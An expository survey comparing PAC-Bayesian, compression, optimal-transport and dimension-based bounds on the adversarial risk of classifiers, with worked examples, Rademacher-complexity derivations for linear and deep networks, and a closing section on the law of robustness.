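# Bounds on adversarial risk: PAC-Bayesian, compression, optimal-transport and dimension-based approaches compared

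## Adversarial risk and what it means to bound it

Adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier makes a mistake when an attacker may alter each input slightly. The subject grew out of the discovery that neural networks which label ordinary photographs well often mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in 2013 and called the altered images adversarial examples. A version of the problem had arisen earlier in spam filtering, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) recall in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*.

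Computing adversarial risk exactly would mean checking every permitted alteration of every possible input, so theorists bound it instead. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") grow with the distance between the trained classifier and a guess made before training. Compression bounds grow with the length of the description needed to reproduce the trained model. Optimal-transport bounds depend on how much of one class's data an attacker can make indistinguishable from another's, which limits how well any classifier can perform. Dimension-based bounds come from the geometry of inputs with thousands of coordinates. These approaches often bound different quantities, so their results can't always be compared directly.

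### The quantities

Let $x$ be an input with $d$ coordinates, $y$ its correct label, and $D$ the distribution of pairs $(x, y)$. A classifier $f$ scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. The attacker may replace $x$ with any point of the ball $B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon\}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, common for images, each pixel's value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the straight-line distance between $x$ and $x'$. For bit strings, the natural measure is Hamming distance, the number of flipped bits.

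The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The margin $\gamma$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a negative margin means an error. A margin loss also counts a correct prediction as an error if its margin is below a chosen positive level. Requiring this margin lets proofs tolerate the changes in scores that come from replacing a network with a slightly different one.

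The adversarial risk of $f$ is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

The empirical adversarial risk $\hat R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the share of the $m$ training examples for which such an $x'$ exists, and the robust generalisation gap is $R_\varepsilon(f) - \hat R_\varepsilon(f)$. The optimal adversarial risk $R^*_\varepsilon$ is the lowest value of $R_\varepsilon(f)$ over all classifiers (strictly an infimum, since there may be no classifier that attains it). Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that for some badly behaved classifiers the event inside the brackets has no well-defined probability under the usual Borel construction. In Euclidean space, working with Lebesgue-measurable sets avoids this problem.

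A small example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose inputs are single numbers and two classes are equally common. Class 0 is uniform between 0 and 1, class 1 is uniform between 1.1 and 2.1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A learner receives ten examples of each class. The largest class-0 example is 0.80 and the smallest class-1 example is 1.14, so the learner puts its threshold halfway between them, at 0.97.

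Without an attacker, this classifier errs on class-0 inputs above 0.97, which make up 1.5% of all inputs. With an attacker, it errs on class-0 inputs above 0.87, which make up 13% of the class and 6.5% of all inputs. The attacker cannot cause errors on class 1, so the adversarial risk is 0.065. On the training data the attacker causes no errors, because it can raise 0.80 only to 0.90 and lower 1.14 only to 1.04, and neither crosses the threshold at 0.97. The empirical adversarial risk is therefore 0, and the generalisation gap is 0.065.

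A better learner could not have brought the risk to zero. Each class-0 input $x$ between 0.9 and 1 can be paired with the class-1 input $x + 0.2$. The attacker can move both to $x + 0.1$, where any classifier must give a single answer and so gets one of them wrong. These pairs cover a tenth of each class, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.05, and a threshold at 1.05 attains this minimum. A coupling is the general form of this pairing. Pydi and Jog note that zero adversarial risk requires classes at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and here they are only $\varepsilon$ apart.

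Any valid upper bound on the learned classifier's risk must be at least 0.065, and any valid lower bound on the risk of all classifiers must be at most 0.05. The difference of 0.015 is the extra risk caused by having too few examples.

### When an attack counts as a success

The definition above compares the prediction at the perturbed point with the label of the original point. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found two other definitions in use. An attack succeeds under the first if the prediction changes, and under the second if the perturbed point lies in the error region, where the classifier's prediction differs from the ground truth $c$ at the same point. The definitions give different results in two examples on strings of random bits.

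| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Parity, learned perfectly, 1 flip | Conjunction, 20 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed label ("corrupted instance") | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | 1 | about one in a million |
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | 1 | below one in a billion |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | 0 | almost exactly 1 |

In the parity case from Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label depends on whether the input has an odd number of ones, and the classifier has learned this rule exactly. Flipping one bit changes the true label, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. Two of the definitions count this as a successful attack on every input, although the classifier never makes a mistake.

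The conjunction case shows the opposite. Inputs have 100 bits, and the true answer is "yes" when 20 particular bits are all 1. Diochnos and colleagues trained a classic algorithm, FIND-S, on such problems. It starts with the rule "yes if all 100 bits are 1" and drops a bit whenever a positive example shows that the bit is unnecessary. A sample of 7,232 random examples almost never contains a positive one, so the algorithm keeps its starting rule. That rule almost always answers "no" and is right about 999,999 times in a million.

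With 20 flips, an attacker can switch on all 20 relevant bits of practically any input. The true answer becomes "yes" but the classifier still outputs "no", so the error-region risk is almost 1. To make the classifier output "yes", the attacker must switch on all the bits that are off, typically about 50 of the 100. The classifier therefore looks extremely robust when risk is measured by missed labels or changed predictions. It fails because its output stays the same when the true answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats such inputs as a separate kind of attack, "invariance adversarial examples".

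Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it counts only real mistakes, as do Gourdeau and colleagues. But evaluating it requires the true label at points that nobody has labelled, whereas the missed-label version needs only the label of $x$. The missed-label version is also the most widely used, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). The choice matters little for accurate image classifiers and small budgets, because the true label hardly ever changes inside the ball. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) call the definitions nearly equivalent in this setting in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*. From here on, adversarial risk means the missed-label version. The main exceptions are some concentration-of-measure theorems, which concern the error region.

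### What attacks and certificates measure

Even the empirical adversarial risk is hard to compute, because deciding whether a neural network is correct throughout the ball of permitted perturbations around a training example is NP-hard. Researchers therefore bound the risk from above and below.

Attacks give a lower bound on the empirical adversarial risk. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at $x$ or at a random point near it, computes how the loss changes with each input coordinate, takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the example is vulnerable, but it can miss such points even when they exist. The share of examples on which PGD succeeds is therefore at most the empirical adversarial risk.

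Certification works from above. Interval bound propagation, for instance, takes the lowest and highest value that each input coordinate can have and carries these limits through the network layer by layer. The result is a box that contains every output the network can produce on the ball, and if the correct class wins everywhere in the box, no attack within the budget can work. But the box also contains outputs that no permitted input produces, so the method fails to certify some examples that are in fact safe. This gives

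$$\text{share broken by the attack} \;\le\; \hat R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \text{share without a certificate}.$$

The interval can be narrow or useless, depending on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network with certification in mind on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$ it withstood a strong attack on 68.39% of images and had certificates for 65.08%, so its adversarial risk on those images is between 31.6% and 34.9%. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples, withstood the attack on 72.41% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Its risk is probably lower than the first network's, but this cannot be confirmed without certificates.

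The share of inputs certified as robust also depends heavily on the verifier. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested one small network for handwritten digits with two verifiers. The verifier that needed less computation certified 14% of the inputs, and the other certified 22%. Applying the second verifier only where the first had failed raised the total for the same network to 36%, against a ceiling of 48%.

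Attack results have a worse record, because their errors make a defence look more robust than it is. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked five published defences with a method that does not rely on gradients. One defence that had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell to 0%. Only adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked examples, kept roughly the same accuracy. Croce and Hein later combined four attacks into a standard package, AutoAttack, and re-evaluated more than fifty defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), robust accuracy dropped in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

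When a bound takes measured errors as input, the attacks it covers depend on how those errors were measured. Write $a(x)$ for the point that a particular attack returns. The attack's success rate on a sample can be used to bound $\Pr[f(a(x)) \neq y]$, its success rate on new data. That probability is at most $R_\varepsilon(f)$, so an upper bound on it need not be an upper bound on adversarial risk, and the success rate of a stronger attack may exceed it. Errors measured under random noise have the same limitation. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves that the risk under sampled perturbations rises with the number of samples but never exceeds the worst-case risk. If the input is instead the share of examples without a certificate, the bound covers every attack within the budget.

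Experimenters usually report the robust generalisation gap for one named attack. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts test accuracy from training accuracy under ten-step PGD. Both accuracies overestimate the true robust accuracy by unknown amounts, so their difference may be larger or smaller than the true gap.

### The simplest guarantee

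Take one classifier, chosen without reference to a set of $n$ held-out examples. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th example has an adversarial perturbation within the budget and 0 otherwise. The $Z_i$ are independent with mean $R = R_\varepsilon(f)$. Write $\hat R$ for their average on the held-out set. For any $t > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[R - \hat R \ge s] \;\le\; e^{-tns}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, e^{t(R - Z_i)} \;\le\; e^{-tns + nt^2/8}.$$

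The second step is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the exponential moment of any centred variable with a range of length 1. Choosing $t = 4s$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

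For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the slack is $\sqrt{2.996/20000} \approx 0.012$. It does not depend on the size of the network or the dimension of the input. If the certifiable network of Melis and colleagues was fixed before anyone looked at the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its adversarial risk at that budget is at most $0.349 + 0.012 = 0.361$ with 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) points out that with no errors, the slack can shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. For zero errors in 10,000 test examples, the exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.0003 on the error rate. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) argued that researchers should routinely report such held-out bounds.

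Few bounds are tighter than held-out bounds, but held-out bounds use data that could have gone into training. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that, on small classification tasks, using 40% of the data to choose a predictor and 60% to test it gave the tightest guarantees, but the resulting predictors had roughly twice the error of those that a PAC-Bayesian method produced. A held-out bound also does not explain why training worked.

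A bound from the training data itself must deal with selection. Training picks a classifier because its error on the sample is low, and part of that may be luck, as with the threshold at 0.97 above. Suppose the choice is from a finite class $A$. The probability that at least one member has a gap of $s$ or more is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $\lvert A\rvert e^{-2ms^2}$. This step is the union bound, and it yields, for all members of $A$ simultaneously,

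$$R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \hat R_\varepsilon(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\lvert A\rvert + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes the logarithmic term to the need to learn which predictor is best. The term adds only modestly to the slack at first. With $m = 10{,}000$, choosing among a thousand classifiers raises the slack from 0.012 to 0.022, and choosing among a million raises it to 0.029. The same calculation applies to tuning a model on its test set.

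A neural network with a million 32-bit weights, however, is one of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities, and with 50,000 training examples the slack is about 15. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality is true but useless. The slack would fall below 1 only if the class were small enough that about 18 kilobytes could identify any member, and this network takes up four megabytes.

One option is to divide the failure probability $\delta$ unequally among the classifiers. If a distribution $P$, chosen before seeing the data, gives classifier $f$ the weight $P(f)$, then $\ln(1/P(f))$ replaces $\ln\lvert A\rvert$, and classifiers with more weight get tighter bounds. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) discusses a sharper form of this result, the Occam's Razor bound. The paper also shows that the complexity term in a PAC-Bayesian bound reduces to $\ln(1/P(f))$ when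 the posterior puts all its weight on one classifier. For infinite classes, the usual substitute for $\ln\lvert A\rvert$ is Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels.

### Vacuous bounds, and bounds from either side

A bound is vacuous if it rules nothing out. An upper bound on an error probability is vacuous if it is 1 or more, and a lower bound is vacuous if it is 0 or less. Vacuous bounds are common even without an attacker. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists an ImageNet classifier with a test error of 0.302. For this classifier, an earlier bound gives a vacuous 1.501, and the paper's own bound gives 0.579.

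A non-vacuous bound can still be uninformative. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an adversarial risk of 0.9, because no perturbation affects it. An upper bound of 0.95 on a trained network's adversarial risk is non-vacuous, but it does not show that the network does better than this constant classifier. Similarly, a lower bound gives no information about the attacker's effect if it is below the error of the best classifier without an attacker.

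If $U$ is a valid upper bound on the adversarial risk of one trained classifier $f$, and $L$ is a valid lower bound for all classifiers, then $L \le R^*_\varepsilon \le R_\varepsilon(f) \le U$. When $L$ is large, no training method can achieve a low adversarial risk at that budget. A small $L$ does not guarantee that a good classifier is within reach, because $L$ may be loose, or the best classifier may need more data or computation than is available. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) expresses $R^*_\varepsilon$ exactly as a transport cost for two classes under the 0-1 loss, which removes the looseness in that setting.

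| Family | Quantity | Side |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayesian | Adversarial risk of a trained network, or of random draws or votes from a posterior over classifiers | Above |
| Compression | Adversarial risk of a model that a short description or a few training examples can reproduce | Above |
| Optimal transport | Optimal adversarial risk, and so the risk of every classifier on the distribution | Mostly below; Wasserstein-ball results bound a trained model's risk from above |
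| Dimension | Robust generalisation gap, through Rademacher complexity | Above |
| Dimension | Adversarial risk of every classifier, through concentration of measure and assumptions about the data or the initial error | Below |

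## How input dimension enters the sample size a robust classifier needs

A network's robustness on its training images may not carry over to new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a residual network that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under attack was about 96% on the training set and 47% on the test set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker may shift every one of them. Several theorists have therefore asked whether the number of training examples must grow with the number of coordinates.

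### Rademacher complexity

For infinite classes, Rademacher complexity takes the place of $\ln\lvert A\rvert$ in the union bound. Let $\mathcal G$ be a set of functions of $(x,y)$, and let $s_1,\dots,s_m$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The complexity of $\mathcal G$ on the training sample is

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal G) = \mathbb E_s\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

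A single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class of 0-1 losses that can produce every pattern of errors on the sample has complexity 1/2. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g$ in the class satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

so a class that can produce every pattern gets a vacuous bound.

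*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof into three steps. The first step bounds how far the largest gap between expected and training loss over the class can stray from its average, using a concentration inequality and the fact that replacing one training example changes the gap by at most $1/m$. The second step replaces the expected loss with the average loss on a fresh "ghost" sample. Swapping a training example with its ghost does not change the joint distribution, so each difference in loss can be multiplied by a random sign. The third step splits the signed differences into two sums, which gives twice the Rademacher complexity. Measuring this complexity on the actual sample instead of averaging over samples adds a small error, which explains the constant 3.

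Nothing in this proof depends on what the loss is, so it also holds for the worst loss in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$. Let $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ be the class of worst-case margins, meaning the lowest margin that each classifier has anywhere in the ball. A loss that falls in a straight line from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$ has slope $1/\gamma$, and a standard contraction lemma turns this slope into a factor:

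$$R_\varepsilon(f) \;\le\; \hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f) + \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f)$ is the share of training examples whose margin the attacker can push to $\gamma$ or below. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018. Any effect of dimension must come from $\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F})$, the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

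### Linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack

Take two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a classifier that predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. Its margin is $y\langle w,x\rangle$. The attacker does most damage by moving each coordinate $x_j$ by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction that lowers the margin. Coordinate $j$ then costs $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the worst-case margin is

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x'\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

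Suppose the learner restricts the weights to $\lVert w\rVert_p\le W$, and define $q$ by $1/p+1/q=1$. Substituting the worst-case margin into the definition of complexity gives

$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) = \frac1m\,\mathbb E_s \sup_{\lVert w\rVert_p\le W}\Big[\sum_i s_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\sum_i s_i\Big].$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The first part yields the ordinary complexity $\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$ of the linear class. The second is at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\,\mathbb E\lvert\sum_i s_i\rvert$ times the largest possible $\lVert w\rVert_1$. The sum of $m$ random signs has variance $m$, so its average absolute value is at most $\sqrt m$. By Hölder's inequality, the largest $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is $Wd^{1/q}$, which occurs when all weights have the same size. Therefore

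$$\mathfrak R(\tilde{\mathcal F}) \;\le\; \mathfrak R(\mathcal F) + \frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt m}.$$

For $p=2$ the dimension factor is $\sqrt d$. For $p=1$, $q$ is infinite and the factor is 1, because the learner has limited the same norm that the attacker exploits. Any added coordinates must share the same total weight, so the attacker gains nothing from them. The following values use CIFAR-10's input dimension and training set size, $d=3{,}072$ and $m=50{,}000$, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, $W=1$ and pixel values between 0 and 1.

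| Constraint on the weights | Largest loss of margin | Ordinary complexity, at most | Added by the attack, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lVert w\rVert_2\le1$ | 1.74 | 0.248 | 0.0078 |
| $\lVert w\rVert_1\le1$ | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.00014 |

The added term is 55 times smaller for $p=1$, but the two rows describe different sets of classifiers. A classifier with 3,072 equal weights and $\ell_2$ norm 1 has $\ell_1$ norm 55.4. The $\ell_1$ constraint would need $W=55.4$ to include it, and the added term would again be 0.0078. The $\ell_1$ constraint helps only if a classifier with a few large weights can perform well. Effective sparsity, discussed with the compression bounds, measures this property.

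The added term is also small compared with the ordinary complexity. If the root mean square pixel value is 0.5, an image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28 and the ordinary complexity for $p=2$ is about 0.12, so the attack adds roughly 6%. Both terms grow like $\sqrt d$ in this case, because an image with more pixels has a larger norm. The attack makes the sample size depend on dimension in a new way only when the data norm stays fixed as $d$ grows.

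Yin and colleagues also prove that the added term is unavoidable. Flipping all the random signs and the sign of $w$ leaves the expected value unchanged but flips the sign of the attack term. Averaging the two versions cancels that term, so the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one. A similar argument cancels the data term instead, so the adversarial complexity is also at least a constant times $\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}/\sqrt m$. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, show that the attack term is at most half of the expression above and that the adversarial complexity is at least $1/(2\sqrt2)$ of it. For $p=2$ in the table, these bounds are 0.0039 and 0.0027.

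This lower bound applies to the complexity of the whole class. It implies that some classifier with $\lVert w\rVert_p\le W$ can have a large gap between training and test loss, but training need not select that classifier. The effect of an attack also depends on how complexity is measured. Cullina and colleagues showed that an attack does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is about $d$, so bounds based on it require a sample proportional to the input dimension even without an attacker.

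Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to attacks in any $\ell_r$ norm, where the dimension factor becomes $\max(1, d^{\,1-1/r-1/p})$. This factor equals 1 whenever $1/r+1/p\ge1$, so dimension adds no penalty for an $\ell_2$ attack on a classifier with bounded $\ell_2$ weights. The $\sqrt d$ in the table arises because an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can move an input a straight-line distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so adding coordinates at a fixed $\varepsilon$ strengthens the attacker.

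Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from nearly the same calculation. They bound two norms of the weights, the $\ell_2$ norm by $M_2$ and the norm that the attacker exploits by $M_q$. The attack then adds $\varepsilon M_q/(2\sqrt m)$, which contains no $d$, and they conclude that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation. Their conclusion differs because they hold both bounds fixed. If only $M_2$ is known and the attack is $\ell_\infty$, the norm that the attacker exploits can be as large as $M_2\sqrt d$, and the dimension factor returns.

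Yin and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, to test this dependence on dimension. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 images at resolutions of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and rescaled pixel values so that each image kept its $\ell_2$ norm. The robust generalisation gap grew with the number of pixels. But each step up in resolution halved the typical pixel value while $\varepsilon$ stayed the same, so the attack became twice as strong relative to the image. The experiment therefore confirms the formula but does not separate the effect of dimension from that of attack strength. In further tests, penalising the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights reduced the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network under PGD.

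The published bound is much looser with more than two classes. Yin and colleagues multiply the attack term by $K\sqrt K$ for $K$ classes, so with ten classes the term contributes $0.49/\gamma$ to the risk bound in the table's $p=2$ case, instead of $0.016/\gamma$.

### Two Gaussians

The bounds so far hold for every data distribution. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) instead studies data drawn from two separated spherical Gaussian distributions, one for each class. Yin and colleagues report that, in this case, ordinary classification needs only a constant number of examples, whereas robust classification under an $\ell_\infty$ attack needs on the order of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

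A simple learner shows where the $\sqrt d$ comes from. Let $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$, where every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner averages $y_ix_i$ over its $m$ examples and uses the result as its weight vector $w$. Each weight then equals the correct value $\theta_j$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$.

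With $d=3{,}072$, $\sigma=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a single training example, the classifier's margin on new inputs has a mean of about 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 1,410, so it errs on roughly 1.5% of them. The errors in the weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates, but the attacker gains from the absolute size of every weight, whether or not its sign is correct. The average absolute weight is about 4.1, so the attack subtracts about 6,250 from every margin and the adversarial risk is about 99%. With 14 examples, the average absolute weight falls to 1.35, the attack subtracts about 2,080, and the adversarial risk drops to about 1.6%.

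When the noise is large, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\sigma/\sqrt m$, and the attack cancels the mean margin unless $m$ exceeds roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. One example is enough for ordinary classification as long as $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, because the mean margin is then several standard deviations above zero. At the upper end of that range, $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so the robust classifier needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. Bhagoji and colleagues later obtained an exact result for learning in a Gaussian model, which belongs with the transport bounds.

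In this model, robust learning can provably need far more data than ordinary learning, even when a good robust linear classifier exists. But the model assumes noise that is independent across coordinates and much larger than the signal. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx55$ is not an estimate of how much more data CIFAR-10 would require.

### Neural networks

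The worst perturbation has a formula for a linear classifier, but for a network it depends on all the weights. The usual proofs add one layer at a time and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed. They fail under attack because changing the last layer changes the worst perturbation, and hence the inputs to every earlier layer.

Khim and Loh avoid the problem by giving the attacker extra power. Their "tree transform" replaces the network with one in which the attacker may choose a different perturbation for every path from the first hidden layer to the output. A network with two hidden layers of two units has four such paths, and one with three hidden layers of 1,000 units has a billion. The worst perturbation along each path has a formula again, since the path begins with a linear function. For a network with $k$ hidden layers, the complexity of the transformed class is at most

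$$\frac{\sqrt{2k\ln2}+1}{\sqrt m}\,\big(F_1B+\varepsilon\,a_1\big)\prod_{j\ge2}\alpha_j ,$$

where $B$ limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the inputs and $F_1$ is the limit on the first layer's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $a_1$ limits the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights entering any first-layer unit, and $\alpha_j$ does the same for layer $j$. The activation functions must be increasing, must equal 0 at 0, and must never magnify differences.

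The bound does not contain $d$ explicitly, although $a_1$ can grow with $d$. A larger drawback is that the training error must now be that of the transformed network. An attacker with a billion separate perturbations may break training examples that no single perturbation can break. The result bounds adversarial risk from above, but it does not bound the robust generalisation gap. The same is true of Yin and colleagues' bound for networks with one hidden layer, which replaces the adversarial loss with a computable upper bound. Their bound depends only logarithmically on dimension if the absolute values of all first-layer weights have a bounded sum. For the true adversarial loss, they prove that a class with bounded spectral norms has a complexity of at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/m}$.

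Awasthi and colleagues work with the true loss for one hidden layer of $n$ units. Their bound contains the linear factor $\max(1,d^{\,1-1/r-1/p})$ and another factor of about $\sqrt{d(n+1)\ln 36}$. The bound on the complexity is about 4.9 for CIFAR-10's dimensions and 100 hidden units, even with weight limits of 1 and the favourable choice $p=1$. Margins in this class cannot exceed 1, so the risk bound is vacuous.

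To remove the extra factor, they group training examples by which hidden units are on, off or exactly at zero under the worst perturbation. The number of groups then replaces $d$ and $n$. Under additional assumptions, they suggest that the number of groups is at most $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is enormous for small perturbation budgets. The argument does not cover $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first bound for deep networks on the true adversarial loss. Their proof compares two networks, with losses $h_1$ and $h_2$, whose worst perturbations of an input are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose $h_1(x_1)\ge h_2(x_2)$. Since $x_2$ is the worst point for the second network, $h_2(x_2)\ge h_2(x_1)$, and therefore

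$$h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_2)\;\le\;h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_1).$$

The difference in adversarial loss is thus at most the difference in ordinary loss at a single point of the ball. Networks with similar weights have similar losses at every point, so a sufficiently fine grid of weight settings approximates the whole class. A grid over $N$ weights has a size exponential in $N$, and a standard integral converts its logarithm into a bound on complexity. For $k$ layers with Frobenius norms at most $M_j$ and an $\ell_r$ attack, the complexity of the adversarial margin loss is at most

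$$\frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt m}\,\max\{1,d^{\,1/2-1/r}\}\,(B+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{N\ln(3k)}\;\prod_j M_j ,$$

where $B$ is now the largest $\ell_r$ norm of a training input and the activations again never magnify differences.

Dimension enters this formula twice. The first factor is $\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, as in the linear case, and it disappears if the learner limits the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights entering each unit. Dimension also enters through $N$, because a first layer with $h$ units has $dh$ weights. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the first factor but no factor like $\sqrt N$, so the dependence through $N$ may come from the method of proof. The table compares the results under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, treating the norm limits and network widths as fixed.

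| Class of classifiers | Dimension factor in the upper bound | In the lower bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\ell_2$ weights | $\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt d$ | True |
| Linear, $\ell_1$ weights | None in the attack term, $\sqrt{\ln d}$ in the ordinary term | None in the attack term | True |
| One hidden layer, $\ell_1$ weights (Awasthi and colleagues) | $\sqrt d$ | Not given | True |
| Deep, Frobenius norms (Xiao and colleagues) | $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | True |
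| Deep, $\ell_1$ weights into each unit (Xiao and colleagues) | $\sqrt d$ | None | True |
| Deep, tree transform (Khim and Loh) | None | Not given | Substitute |

Complexity falls as $1/\sqrt m$ with sample size $m$, so a factor of $\sqrt d$ means $m$ must grow in proportion to $d$ to keep complexity fixed, and a factor of $d$ means it must grow in proportion to $d^2$.

The deep-network bound is far too large to predict any error rate. Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG-type networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the bounds for CIFAR-10 exceeded $10^9$. As evidence for the theory, they compared networks and found that adversarially trained ones had larger products of weight norms, relative to their margins, than normally trained ones. For VGG-19, the gap between training and test error was 10.45 percentage points after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was 26.34 points on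 clean images and 58.90 points under PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$. This ordering matches the formula, but comparing such loose upper bounds cannot show that weight norms cause the gap. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, did reduce the gap, but it also made the training data harder to fit.

*Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) applies the same grids and integral to a narrower class, networks whose layers are modelled on the steps of an optimisation algorithm. Its complexity measure contains no maximum over perturbations, so its guarantee does not cover every attack within the budget.

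### The law of robustness

Another line of theory connects dimension with the size of the network. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the output by at most $Lt$, so a small $L$ limits how much any attacker can change the output. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a law of robustness for a broad family of distributions, under which a model whose training error is below the level of the label noise needs on the order of $md$ parameters to have a small $L$. For CIFAR-10, $md$ is about 154 million. Wu and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on the distribution and proved that $L$ must be at least of order $m^{1/d}$, whatever the number of parameters.

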